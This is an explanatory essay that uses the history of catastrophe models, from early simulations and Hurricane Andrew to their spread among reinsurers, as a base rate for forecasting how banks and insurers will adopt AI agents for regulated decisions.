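# Forecasting the Uptake of AI Agents in Regulated Finance from the History of Catastrophe Models

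## What is a catastrophe model, and why compare AI agents with it?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of many possible disasters, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, that estimates the losses each would cause to a set of insured properties. Vendors have sold such models since 1987. Insurers largely ignored them until Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and now use them to price property insurance, decide how much protection to buy for themselves and justify their prices to regulators. That history may help forecast how fast banks and insurers will use AI agents in regulated financial decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using software tools, with limited human direction.

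### The firms and officials around a model

A primary insurer sells policies to households and firms. Most claims are independent, since a fire in one customer's kitchen does not make a fire in another's more likely. But after a hurricane, thousands of customers claim in the same week. Primary insurers therefore buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which can spread the risk over portfolios from around the world. A reinsurance broker arranges the contract and may also run the catastrophe model. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018), an insurer that wants to use a model must either rely on its broker or another third party, or pay for training, software and hardware. Rating agencies, which grade insurers' financial strength, use model output to judge whether an insurer could survive a very bad year.

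In the United States, insurance is regulated at the state level. An insurer that wants to change its prices sends the state regulator a rate filing with the proposed prices and the evidence for them. The Federal Reserve economist Heitfield (2026) writes in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* that in most states the regulator must approve the prices before or shortly after they take effect. Heitfield describes two ways a catastrophe model affects a household's premium. The primary insurer uses the model to assess the house. Reinsurers, rating agencies and investors use it to assess the insurer, whose reinsurance and financing costs can then be passed on to the customer.

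### From a storm to an insured loss

An insurer has enough car accident claims to average them, but disasters are too rare for that. Before catastrophe models, some insurers used a rule of thumb of doubling their largest past loss, according to The Actuary Magazine's *Insights* (2025). Even a long record can omit the event that matters most. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that 150 years of Texas history contain no Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, though one could strike.

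A catastrophe model replaces the short historical record of disasters with a long simulated one. The modellers first build an event catalogue, a list of thousands of possible events, each with a path, a strength and a yearly rate of occurrence. The Florida hurricane models all start from the same government database of storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s, but each vendor filters and adjusts it differently. The model then calculates the intensity of each event at every insured address, using, for example, peak wind speed for a hurricane, water depth for a flood or flame length for a wildfire.

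The model then uses damage functions, which are equations that convert an intensity into the fraction of a building's value that is lost. Different buildings need different equations, depending on their material (such as brick or wood), their use as a shop or a home, and features such as shutters, so a single model can contain tens of thousands of them. Identical houses can still suffer different damage in the same wind, for example if a tile from next door breaks a window and lets the wind in, so the model attaches a range of uncertainty to the average damage. Finally, the model applies the policy's financial terms, such as the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) and any limit on what the insurer pays.

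Suppose a simulated storm does 10% damage to a house worth $207,500, and the customer's deductible is 2% of the house's value. Of the $20,750 in damage, the customer pays $4,150 and the insurer pays $16,600. A weaker storm that does 2% damage costs the insurer nothing. This last step, applying the deductible, can greatly reduce the insurer's expected losses. The American Academy of Actuaries ran 100,000 hypothetical Florida homes through a model and found that a 2% deductible removed 73% of expected hurricane losses in inland Orange County, but only 20% in Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys and faces much stronger winds.

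### A worked example

The model does this for every property and every storm, then adds up the results in a table of events, rates and losses. A real table has thousands of rows, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Chance in a year of at least one loss this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | $1bn | $0.10bn | 11.8% |
| B | 0.02 | $10bn | $0.20bn | 2.5% |
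| C | 0.005 | $30bn | $0.15bn | 0.5% |

The average annual loss is the mean modelled loss per year. It is calculated by multiplying each event's rate by its loss and adding the results, which gives $0.45bn here. Almost no year has a loss close to this average, and in about 88% of years none of the three events happens.

Insurers build premiums on the average annual loss. In the American Academy of Actuaries' example, the hurricane part of the premium for an average Florida home worth $207,500 starts with an average annual loss of $548. The Academy adds $1,097 as a risk load, which pays for the capital an insurer must hold against a disaster, and $609 for expenses, for a total of $2,254. The risk load in this example is the standard deviation of the modelled losses, so the average annual loss and the risk load both depend on the model.

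The last column of the table gives three points on the exceedance probability curve, which shows the probability that a year's losses exceed each amount. The calculation assumes that events follow independent Poisson processes, meaning that each strikes at random at a constant average rate. The documentation for the actuarial software package aggregate describes this as the standard assumption. If events of some size have a combined yearly rate r, the chance of a year without any is exp(−r), and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−r). Events B and C both cause losses of $10bn or more, and their combined rate is 0.025, so the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − exp(−0.025), or about 2.5%. Only C reaches $30bn, so the chance of a loss that large is 1 − exp(−0.005), or about 0.5%.

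The choice of formula matters little when events are rare. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, assumes each event happens at most once a year and finds the chance of a year with no events by multiplying the chances that each one does not happen. For the paper's five hurricanes, this method gives an 8.7% chance of at least one in a year, compared with 8.6% from the Poisson formula.

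The probable maximum loss is the loss exceeded with a stated small probability in a year, so despite its name it is not a maximum. The term comes from fire insurance in the early 1900s, where it meant the largest loss a building was likely to suffer if its fire protection worked. In the example, the 1-in-100 probable maximum loss is $10bn, because the chance of a loss above $10bn is 0.5%, within the 1% allowed, while the chance of a loss above $1bn is 2.5%. At 1 in 250, a level that *aggregate* associates with the rating agencies AM Best and S&P, it is $30bn.

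The 1-in-200 level, which European solvency rules use, falls almost exactly on the step between the two. The loss at that level is $10bn, but it would be $30bn if the modellers raised the rate of event C from 0.005 to 0.0051. The same revision would add only $3m to the average annual loss. A real catalogue has far more events, so its curve is smoother, but measures of extreme loss still depend heavily on rates that nobody can check against much historical data.

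These figures count the largest single event in a year, which *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (2017) defines as the occurrence version of the curve. Insurers also use an aggregate version, which adds up all the events in a year. On the aggregate curve, the chance of exceeding $10bn in the example rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, mainly because A and B can strike in the same year. Vendors can produce either curve by simulating many years and ranking the yearly losses. *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics*, from the vendor Verisk, explains that in a catalogue of 10,000 simulated years, the 40th largest yearly loss has an exceedance probability of 0.40% and is the 250-year loss.

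A "250-year loss" is one that has a 0.4% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year, so it can occur two years running. Contracts now use such terms. For example, the American Academy of Actuaries describes a hypothetical set of homes with a 100-year hurricane loss of $1.315bn and a 250-year loss of $1.902bn. A reinsurer might agree to cover the losses between those amounts. Both sides would then know that, if the model is right, the cover has a 1% chance of paying anything in a given year and a 0.4% chance of paying in full.

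### What an AI agent does differently

A catastrophe model produces numbers, and a person still has to set the premium, buy the reinsurance or turn the customer away. An AI agent can take that next step itself. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, distinguishes three generations of AI in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Machine learning makes predictions or recommendations from data, generative AI produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI plans and carries out the several tasks that make up a goal. Firms can build agents on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model usually developed by another company.

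Given a claim for a damaged roof, a model that only returns a number might put the repair at $9,000 and the chance of fraud at 3%. An agent could read the claim, look up the policy, ask the customer for photographs, compare them with the wind record, decide what the insurer owes and send the payment. Its mistakes may reach the customer before any employee sees them. In comments to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms be able to trace an agent's actions and tell them apart from those of people and ordinary software. This is much less of a problem with a tool that only returns an estimate.

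### Four meanings of "adopted"

An insurer can use either tool in several ways, so a forecast has to specify which use it is about. The table's example is an imaginary home insurer that has bought a catastrophe model and an AI agent for handling claims.

| Kind of use | Catastrophe model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trial use: the firm tests the tool | Analysts run old policies through the model and compare the results with past claims | The agent works through closed claims, and nobody acts on its output |
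| Working use: the tool regularly helps staff who decide | An underwriter looks at the modelled loss before accepting a beachfront house | The agent assembles the file and drafts a recommendation for a claims adjuster |
| Decision use: the output determines a price, limit, approval or payment | The modelled average annual loss sets part of the premium | The agent approves and pays claims below $5,000 |
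| Recognised use: a regulator accepts the output as evidence | The state accepts modelled losses in a rate filing | A regulator accepts the agent's assessments as evidence that the insurer settled claims fairly |

The insurer's chief executive could truthfully say "we have adopted it" in any of these rows, and news coverage rarely shows which one applies. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that financial firms already use agentic AI for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, which fits working use and decision use equally well.

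Some cases are close to the boundary between working use and decision use. A large international bank has an agent that proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and the bank's analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. This is working use because people decide, but it would effectively become decision use if the analysts stopped reading the proposals closely. A single agent can also be in both kinds of use. In October 2026 the FSB said that firms should set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported. An agent with such a trigger is in working use when it must seek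 approval and in decision use otherwise.

Firms also do not have to move through the four rows in order. An insurer can use a model to decide how much reinsurance to buy without asking a regulator to accept the output in a rate filing. Official adoption does not guarantee use, either. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, published a handbook on catastrophe models. A working group later surveyed the states and found that they were not using the handbook and that some had never heard of it, according to the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025).

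### Why the comparison is tempting, and how little one case can prove

Catastrophe models and AI agents both come largely from outside the firms that use them, and both are hard to inspect. Catastrophe-model vendors publish technical documentation but treat some core assumptions as trade secrets, and users cannot alter most of the workings. A draft primer from the NAIC (2024) says that state regulators do not always have the expertise to confirm or contradict a model's findings, and that some vendors show them formulas only under confidentiality agreements. The FSB warns that AI's complexity and limited explainability could also make firms more likely to rely on a faulty model.

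The markets for catastrophe models and AI agents also look similar. Insurers and banks both answer to supervisors who can ask how they reached a decision. Few companies supply catastrophe models. Heitfield counts five with hurricane models approved for use in Florida as of 2025, plus one public university model. The FSB lists supplier concentration among the risks firms should manage when they buy AI from third parties.

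A forecaster would use this resemblance to find a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases, and then adjust it for whatever is different this time. A single past case gives a very weak starting point. About five years passed between the first sales of catastrophe models and Hurricane Andrew. The simplest assumption is that such an event is equally likely to come at any moment, which means the waits follow an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, one observed wait of five years gives a 90% confidence interval for the average wait of under 2 years to about 97. Ten comparable cases with the same average would narrow it to between 3 and 9 years.

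More cases would help only if the forecaster did not choose them because they succeeded. Catastrophe models have a well-documented history because insurers came to depend on them. Tools that insurers tried and dropped leave fewer records, so a set of famous cases tends to make adoption look faster and more certain than it was.

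## Why did insurers ignore the models before 1992 and want them afterwards?

By the time Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, researchers had been simulating disasters for more than twenty years and vendors had been selling catastrophe models for five. Most insurers did not want the models, because their own methods were simpler and had never cost them much, and because the models' loss estimates sounded absurd. After Andrew they wanted the models, but so much else changed over the following year that it is hard to say what persuaded them.

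### From pin maps to simulated storms

After large city fires in the 1800s, American insurers began pinning each property they covered on a map to avoid insuring too many buildings on one block. Mathewson's *From Pin Maps to the World Wide Web* (2001) recounts that insurers extended the practice to windstorms in the 1930s but had almost given it up by the 1960s, because it was slow and expensive and few severe disasters had struck.

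By then Don Friedman, a researcher at Travelers Insurance, was using computers to simulate disasters. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a Travelers team helped evaluate the national flood insurance fund in the 1960s with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to find the range of possible results. In *Insurance and the Natural Hazards*, Friedman (1972) estimated the risk to the 625,000 homes in the San Francisco area if 170 years of past earthquakes happened again. *Foundation and Development of Natural Catastrophe Modeling*, a scholarly history, calls him arguably the field's chief pioneer.

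Travelers used Friedman's hurricane model only for its own projections. Mathewson says it relied on too few storms to estimate how likely a given loss was. Karen Clark, who founded the first catastrophe-modelling company, made the same criticism in an interview with Boston University (2010). An insurer that knows a storm would cost it $2bn still cannot set a price without knowing whether to expect that storm every 10 years or every 1,000. Clark and Mathewson both built later models, so they are not neutral judges. Friedman's replay of 170 years does include a rough measure of frequency, though it omits any earthquake missing from the record.

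Clark joined the insurer Commercial Union in 1982. Its sales staff had reached a limit on the number of coastal policies they could sell and asked where the limit came from. Clark recalls that some people in a room had simply picked a number. Commercial Union asked her to find a better method but later closed her research group. She told Carrier Management (2021) that she continued the work in the evenings and at weekends.

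Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, set out the approach that vendors still broadly follow. She started with the 113 hurricanes that struck the US coast from 1900 to 1985, about 1.3 a year. For each simulated year, her program drew the number of hurricanes from a distribution fitted to this record, then gave each one a landfall point, central pressure, size, forward speed and direction. She smoothed the historical frequencies along the coast so that a simulated hurricane could hit a stretch where none had been recorded. The program then calculated wind and damage for each zip code.

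Clark simulated 2,000 years of losses for an imaginary insurer with $7.2bn of insured property. The insurer's average annual loss was $9m, but its 1-in-100-year loss was $118m, 13 times as much. An insurer could easily operate for decades without a loss that large.

She also stated the method's main weakness: "There are no actual data to compare to the model output." She could check that her simulated hurricanes resembled real ones, but insurers seldom had enough loss data to test the damage estimates. She argued that insurers had to make these decisions anyway and had no good alternative. An insurer happy with its existing method had little reason to be convinced.

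Michael Wacek, an actuary at the reinsurance broker E.W. Blanch, read the paper and told his executives to hire Clark, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Karen Clark Model Citizen* (2012). Clark wanted her own company instead, and founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987 with Blanch as its first client and a major source of its early money. Mathewson, who led Blanch's side of the work, remembers a different order. He recalls that a joint venture between Clark and Blanch produced the first commercial hurricane model, CATALYST, in 1987, and that Clark then formed AIR and developed a second model, CATMAP, for reinsurers. Hemant Shah and Weimin Dong founded Risk Management Solutions (RMS) in California at about the same time, and turned earthquake research from Stanford University into a commercial model. Other firms followed within a few years.

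### Thirty clients in five years

AIR still had only about 30 clients in 1992, all of them reinsurers. Most were in London, according to Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022).

Most insurers estimated their hurricane losses from their premiums. Suppose an insurer assumes that its worst hurricane would cost five times its annual coastal premium. It collects $10m for covering $2bn of houses, so it estimates a worst loss of $50m. Twenty years later it covers $6bn of houses, but competition has held the premium to $15m. Its estimate has risen by half, to $75m, but a hurricane that destroys the same share of the houses would now cost three times as much as before. Clark describes a similar mismatch in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*. Florida's population doubled between 1970 and 1990, and premiums grew more slowly than the value of the insured property.

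Reinsurers had little information to help them correct the error. Todd Billeter, who underwrote property reinsurance in 1992, said in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that he and his colleagues looked at insured values for a whole state and would have found county figures remarkably detailed. Reinsurers also estimated an insurer's share of a loss from its share of the industry's premiums. That method would treat two insurers of the same size alike, even if one insured only houses on the beach. Clark wrote in PropertyCasualty360 (2016) that primary insurers left it to their brokers to work out how much reinsurance they needed.

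Reinsurers had made money with these methods for decades, and no major hurricane had struck near a large city in that time. But quiet years are weaker evidence than they seem. If a very costly hurricane strikes once every 20 years on average, the chance of 20 years without one is exp(−1), or 37%. Clark's 1986 paper warned that in such a period insurers might compete for coastal business until the part of the premium meant for catastrophes disappeared.

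*In Nature's Casino* (Lewis, 2007) describes Clark's visit to Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, about two years after she wrote the paper. Underwriters there assumed that even the worst catastrophe would cost a few billion dollars, while her model produced single storms costing more than $30bn. She spoke for 45 minutes and nobody asked a question.

Clark told Business Insurance that even companies that used the models before Andrew did not really believe the numbers. Mathewson recalls that insurers valued the models mainly as a benchmark for negotiating the price of reinsurance. Primary insurers saw little use for them in deciding where to sell policies.

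### Why Hurricane Hugo reassured insurers

Hurricane Hugo struck South Carolina in 1989 and cost insurers about $4bn. Until then, no disaster anywhere had cost them more than $1bn, according to Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR. AIR had been in business for two years when Hugo struck, so the record loss might have led insurers to seek out its models.

Many insurers used Hugo, rather than models, to estimate the worst case. Hugo was a Category 4 hurricane, and people thought of it as having hit Charleston, a sizeable city. Since it cost $4bn, they reasoned that a hurricane anywhere on the US coast could hardly cost more than $7bn. The $7bn figure may have come from a 1986 industry study, which appears in the Insurance Research Council's *Research Publications* and traced two hypothetical $7bn hurricanes through the insurance system.

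But Hugo's strongest winds had missed Charleston and struck a sparsely populated stretch of coast to the north. Charleston was also a poor guide to the cost of a hurricane in South Florida. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) noted that the Miami area had nearly four times as many people, and put the maximum winds of Hugo and Andrew at almost the same speed. Meteorologists later upgraded Andrew to Category 5, so wind explains some of the difference between the two losses, but much of it came from where the storms landed.

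Insurers' reserves also suffered little damage from Hugo or from the Loma Prieta earthquake, which struck northern California in the same year. Mathewson describes an industry-wide "yawn" after the two disasters and recalls that reinsurance remained cheap and easy to buy. Business Insurance, however, says Hugo alerted underwriters to how destructive an American hurricane could be. Both accounts could be right, since an underwriter could take hurricanes more seriously and still believe in a $7bn ceiling.

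### Andrew and the $13bn estimate

Andrew came ashore near Homestead, south of Miami, early on 24 August 1992, and AIR estimated the loss after landfall. In Clark's most direct account, *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, the storm had already made landfall, and she needed a few hours to find the courage to tell her clients that insured losses could exceed $13bn. Lewis gives consistent times, with landfall at 5am and an estimate by 9am, which Clark then faxed to insurers. Boston University's profile of Clark places the estimate before landfall, and her 2016 article places it during landfall.

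By 9am Clark knew Andrew's path and strength, so her model only had to calculate how much property was in the way and how badly the wind would damage it. Andrew was a real test of those calculations, but hardly tested the yearly rates that the model gave to different storms, which the average annual loss and the exceedance probability curve depend on. One hurricane cannot show whether to expect such a loss every 10 years or every 100. Clark had made a similar point in 1986, when she wrote that the model was for projecting long-run average costs and that nobody should expect it to match the loss from a single event.

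It is also unclear how firm the number was. Clark writes that she warned of losses that could exceed $13bn, while Churney and Ma write that AIR estimated losses as high as $13bn. Lewis gives the figure as $13bn "give or take". The final loss of $15.5bn is consistent with Clark's version but above Churney and Ma's upper limit.

Her clients did not believe it, and one bet her £5 that the loss would stay below $6bn. A Lloyd's underwriter asked how much a few mobile homes and an Air Force base could cost. Someone else at Lloyd's argued that Andrew must have cost less than Hugo, because Hugo had hit Charleston and Andrew had missed Miami.

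Newspapers from the time confirm that most early estimates were far too low. On 15 September, three weeks after Andrew's landfall, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still put insured damage at $7.8bn. It quoted an executive at the rating agency A.M. Best who expected only a few insurers to fail. Nine days later, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the insurer Prudential had quadrupled its estimate of its losses. Prudential explained that hurricanes had generally destroyed at most 30% to 40% of the value of insured properties, but Andrew was averaging 50%.

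At least one person estimated Andrew's losses more accurately than AIR without using its model. The Independent's *Hurricane may cost firms dollars 15bn*, published the day after landfall, quoted the head of a firm of loss assessors whose "best educated guess" was $15bn. That guess had no further use once the claims were in, but AIR's model could also estimate each insurer's losses from storms that had not happened yet.

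Insurers took months to settle the claims and learn what Andrew had cost them. Clark said in Insurance & Technology's *Catastrophe Modelers Credit Hurricane Andrew with Jump-Starting Business* that insurers took about nine months to grasp the size of the loss, and elsewhere she has said "more than six months". Eleven insurers became insolvent.

### What changed after Andrew

The loss gave insurers a strong reason to reconsider their methods. The Christian Science Monitor put the capital of US property and casualty insurers at about $160bn, so Andrew's cost equaled almost 10% of it, compared with 2.5% for a loss the size of Hugo's. In Dade County, which includes Miami, Andrew cost insurers more than all the premiums they had ever collected there, according to Lewis. Clark calculated that the loss could have reached $60bn if the storm had landed closer to downtown Miami. Bill Nelson, who had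 no model to sell and later became Florida's insurance commissioner, told UPI's *Insurers still feel impact of Andrew* (2002) that the thought of what would have happened if Andrew had turned was what shook the market.

AIR's forecast had also turned out to be roughly right while most others were wrong. Clark told Lewis that nobody called to congratulate her, but that many people called to buy the model. The forecast was not very public, though. AIR had faxed it to its clients, so other insurers may have heard about it only later, or not at all.

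After Hurricane Andrew, reinsurers raised their prices and cut back the cover they offered in Florida. Clark told Johnson (2017), in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, that immediately after the storm reinsurers also demanded to know how much property each primary insurer covered in every county. Insurers that had tracked only their premiums now had to collect the data that a catastrophe model needs, which removed one of the main obstacles to using one.

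The change affected insurance buyers as well. Before Andrew, the Miami-Dade school district bought $150m of property cover from two insurers for $770,000 a year. Its former risk officer told Business Insurance that afterwards it needed 26 insurers, most of them in London, and paid $7.5m. Its deductible for wind damage rose tenfold to $10m. At prices like these, it is worth paying for a better estimate of how much cover to buy.

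The high prices attracted eight well-funded new catastrophe reinsurers, which started up in Bermuda after the storm. They had no long claims record and relied on models instead, as Robert Muir-Wood of RMS explained to Business Insurance. Mathewson says that they used models to set prices and to decide whether to offer an insurer cover. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) called them "moguls of doom" and traced their success to their willingness to bet on the models. The Bermuda reinsurers had no older method to give up, so they could adopt the models without anyone having to persuade experienced underwriters to switch.

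Further disasters and the rating agencies gave insurers more reason to use models. The Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles cost insurers about $13bn in 1994. The Kobe earthquake in Japan followed in 1995, and Florida created a commission to review hurricane models the same year. A.M. Best and other rating agencies began to take modelled losses into account. Mathewson writes that after Andrew and Northridge, insurers realised they would need models to keep an adequate rating and to obtain reinsurance. An insurer could now have good reason to buy a model even if its managers doubted the results.

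### Which of these changes mattered most?

Within five years of the models first going on sale, Hurricane Hugo and then Hurricane Andrew broke the record for insured losses, but insurers turned to the models only after Andrew. A forecaster who counted only Andrew would overestimate how often a shock leads firms to adopt a new tool.

The comparison with Hugo is much less useful for judging the other explanations, because nearly everything that followed Andrew was missing in 1989. Reinsurance was still easy to buy, if Mathewson remembers correctly, and the Bermuda reinsurers did not exist. Clark, recalling Hugo, mentions no forecast that surprised the industry. Even a perfect forecast would have persuaded few people, because a $4bn loss was consistent with both the models and the belief that losses could not exceed $7bn. Andrew's $15.5bn loss was impossible under that belief but unremarkable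 in AIR's simulations, which included Florida hurricanes costing more than $40bn.

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 could in principle separate the effect of a huge loss from that of a successful forecast. They did more damage than Andrew, according to UPI, and no terrorism model had a success like AIR's. Insurers should therefore have adopted terrorism models as readily as hurricane models if a huge loss was enough, but held back if they needed to see a forecast come true. Insurance Journal's *Preparing for Worst, Cat Modelers Say More Destruction Ahead* (2005) describes a conference at which speakers presented terrorism scenarios alongside hurricanes and earthquakes. This is evidence that vendors were promoting terrorism models, but the test depends on how far insurers relied on them.

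Even if insurers were slow to adopt terrorism models, it would be hard to tell why. The method in Clark's 1986 paper assumes that the rates and strengths of events follow stable distributions. That is reasonable for hurricanes over a few decades, but terrorists can change their targets when defences change. Insurers might therefore have distrusted a terrorism model because the method suited the problem badly, whether or not they also wanted proof that the model worked.

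Clark recalled that reinsurers demanded county data immediately after Andrew, and that people took six to nine months to grasp the size of the loss. If so, the demand for better data began before most people knew that AIR had been right. This suggests that the damage itself prompted the first demand, but the evidence is weak because both recollections come from one person, many years later.

The story of the $13bn forecast comes mainly from Clark, AIR and journalists who interviewed them. The brokers and underwriters whom Business Insurance interviewed for Hurricane Andrew's thirtieth anniversary instead describe mispriced risks, poor data and a shortage of cover, and none mentions the forecast. Clark herself does not give the forecast all the credit. She told Boston University, "What finally changed this was not the model. It was Hurricane Andrew."

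Most of the other explanations are hard to separate because one led to the next. The loss caused the shortage of reinsurance, the shortage raised prices, and high prices drew investors to Bermuda. Nobody can observe what the Bermuda reinsurers would have done without the loss.

The forecast's effect is easier to isolate, because the storm would have caused the same damage if AIR had never sent its fax. Without the fax, insurers would still have known that $7bn was too low, but they could have kept their old methods and raised the ceiling to, say, $20bn. They had responded to Hugo in much the same way. AIR's success gave established insurers a reason to change the method as well as the number. The Bermuda reinsurers needed less persuading, because they had no long record of their own on which to base a new rule of thumb. Even so, the forecast may have influenced which model they chose. James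 Stanard, a former chief executive of the Bermuda reinsurer RenaissanceRe, was among Clark's early clients.

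## How fast did the models spread, and into which uses first?

By the late 1990s most reinsurers that covered catastrophes were probably using models. The evidence consists of scattered client counts, trade-press reports, one survey of actuaries and one broker's estimate, and hardly any of it shows what share of any given group of firms used a model. The few numbers available are therefore consistent with adoption taking 5 years or 20.

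### What the figures counted

The earliest count is AIR's roughly 30 clients in 1992. Larsen (1998), in *Daily Mail buys US software company*, reported that AIR's rival RMS had 300 insurers and reinsurers as clients in January 1998. The two figures come from different companies, and the first leaves out any clients RMS had in 1992, so they are weak evidence of a tenfold rise in under six years. Adding client lists together would not help much either, because firms that licensed models from several vendors would be counted more than once. An RMS press release from about 2003 reported more than 400 clients, but by then they included trading companies and other financial institutions.

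Fortune estimated in 1997 that the new Bermuda reinsurers held 25% of the catastrophe reinsurance market. *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (1997) put Bermuda's share at under 1% five years earlier. The new reinsurers built their business on models, so firms that used models wrote at least a quarter of the market by 1997, and older reinsurers with models would add to that share.

Model users' share of the market can grow faster than their share of firms, though. If 5 of 100 reinsurers use models and eight more open that all use them, the newcomers could take a quarter of the business while the share of firms using models rises only from 5% to 12%. This could happen without any of the older firms changing its methods.

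Business Insurance reported in April 1995 that underwriters were using catastrophe models to decide how much cover to offer and at what size of loss it should begin. In August 1997 it called the models "now widely used". The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reported in about 1997 that most reinsurers used only one or two vendors' programs (*Nifty software cushions Renaissance against hard times*). That implies most used at least one, but the article was about RenaissanceRe, which ran six and benefited from the comparison. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2006), in a review of twenty years of modelling, also dated wide use to the late 1990s.

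In 1996 the Casualty Actuarial Society (1997) surveyed its members about geo-coded data, meaning data tied to a place such as a zip code or street address. Of the 152 actuaries who replied, 36.8% used it to monitor catastrophe exposure and 48% did not use it at all. Catastrophe models work best with such data, but these figures are only a rough guide to model use, because an insurer can map its policies without running a model and can run a model on county totals. One respondent at a reinsurer left both the data collection and the modelling to brokers and clients. The margin of error would be about 8 percentage points if the sample were random, but actuaries who cared about the subject were presumably more likely to reply, and several may have worked for the same company.

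Julie Serakos, an executive at the broker Willis, estimated in Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Models No Substitute for Experienced Underwriters* (2005) that about 80% of the reinsurance industry used catastrophe models "in some capacity". This is the number that looks most like an adoption rate, but the article gives no count or method, and the 80% could refer to firms or premiums. "In some capacity" covers everything from trying out a model to using it in decisions.

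The estimate also looks low beside a claim in *Catastrophe Models from AIR, an ISO Subsidiary, Support CRESTAplus*, a press release from 2002 or later. Clark's old company, by then called AIR Worldwide, said that virtually all the reinsurers that received data from insurers outside the United States used one of its two programs. A vendor has reason to exaggerate, but both figures could be roughly right, because some reinsurers cover only life insurance or car accidents and have no use for a hurricane model.

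Serakos added that primary insurers were only beginning to use models. Four years earlier, the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001) had said that insurers had widely adopted them for setting hurricane and earthquake rates. Serakos may have meant insurers that licensed the software themselves, which she went on to discuss. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Riding Out the Storm*, reinsurers and large insurers used the models first, while others relied on their brokers. The fees were substantial, as RMS's revenue in 1996 was $24.2m, or about $80,000 for each of the 300 clients it had a year later. A count of users would include small insurers that relied on brokers and never ran the software themselves, which a count of licences would miss.

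| Date | Source | Evidence | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Insurance & Technology | AIR has about 30 clients | No denominator |
| 1995 | Business Insurance | Underwriters use models to set the terms of cover | No figure |
| 1996 | Casualty Actuarial Society | 36.8% monitor catastrophe exposure with geo-coded data | 152 actuaries, not firms; data use, not model use |
| 1997 | Fortune | New Bermuda reinsurers hold 25% | The catastrophe reinsurance market |
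| 1997 | Business Insurance | Models "now widely used" | No figure |
| About 1997 | The Royal Gazette | Most reinsurers use one or two programs | Reinsurers, but no count |
| January 1998 | Larsen | RMS has 300 clients | No denominator |
| 2001 | American Academy of Actuaries | Insurers have widely adopted models for hurricane and earthquake rates | No figure |
| About 2003 | RMS | RMS has more than 400 clients | No denominator; includes firms outside insurance |
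| 2005 | Insurance Journal | About 80% use models "in some capacity" | "The reinsurance industry", undefined |

### From buying reinsurance to meeting capital rules

The evidence is better on the order in which firms found uses for the models than on how fast the models spread, although several uses began within a few years of each other.

The models were first used mainly in reinsurance. Reinsurers were AIR's earliest clients, and *Modelling cat risk* (Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine, 2017) dates wider use to the mid-1990s, when insurers began running models, usually with a broker's help, to produce the data they needed to buy reinsurance. Reinsurers could then use the data to set prices and manage their whole portfolio. According to the article, whose writer ran a reinsurance investment firm, virtually all reinsurers and most large insurers tried to copy this approach over the next 10 to 15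 years.

Catastrophe models fitted easily into the way reinsurers already set prices, because an underwriter could replace one number with the model's estimate and keep the rest of the method. *Measuring and Managing Catastrophe Risk*, a paper by Kozlowski and Mathewson from about 1995, describes the "payback" method. For a contract that pays up to $25m once the insurer's loss exceeds $25m, an underwriter who expected to pay the full amount once every 5 years would charge $5m a year, plus expenses, profit and a load for risk. If a model puts the chance of that loss at 5% a year, the expected gap between such losses is 20 years, and the same formula gives $1.25m a year before those additions.

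Reinsurers did not have good data to put into the models at first. They had relied on insurers' statewide market shares, but Kozlowski and Mathewson found that these had very little relation to the insurers' actual losses from Andrew. They write that the more technical reinsurers requested county figures in late 1993. Clark remembered that request as immediate, but their paper was written much closer to the time. If late 1993 is correct, the request came after insurers had learned that AIR was right, so the damage alone may not explain the request.

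Even at RenaissanceRe, the models alone did not determine the price. An underwriter on the telephone with a broker could enter a contract's details and see results from up to six models within a minute. The results often differed, and the underwriter had to work out why with the modelling staff. The Royal Gazette's *Computer models are not infallible* describes a contract for which reinsurers' quotes differed by 20% to 30%, which surprised people who had expected models to bring prices together. In such cases clients and the leading reinsurers settled on a compromise. Competition also affected prices, and by 1997 a RenaissanceRe executive was complaining to Fortune that rivals were selling cover for less than the expected losses. Much of what people called adoption in these years was therefore working use, or decision use followed by a good deal of bargaining.

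Reinsurers began using models to control their exposure at about the same time as they began using them to set prices. Previously, they had limited how much cover they sold in each of a set of fairly arbitrary geographic zones. With a model, a reinsurer could check whether a new contract would lose money in the same simulated storms as the contracts it already had. Primary insurers could similarly find out which of their sales agents were selling too many policies in dangerous places.

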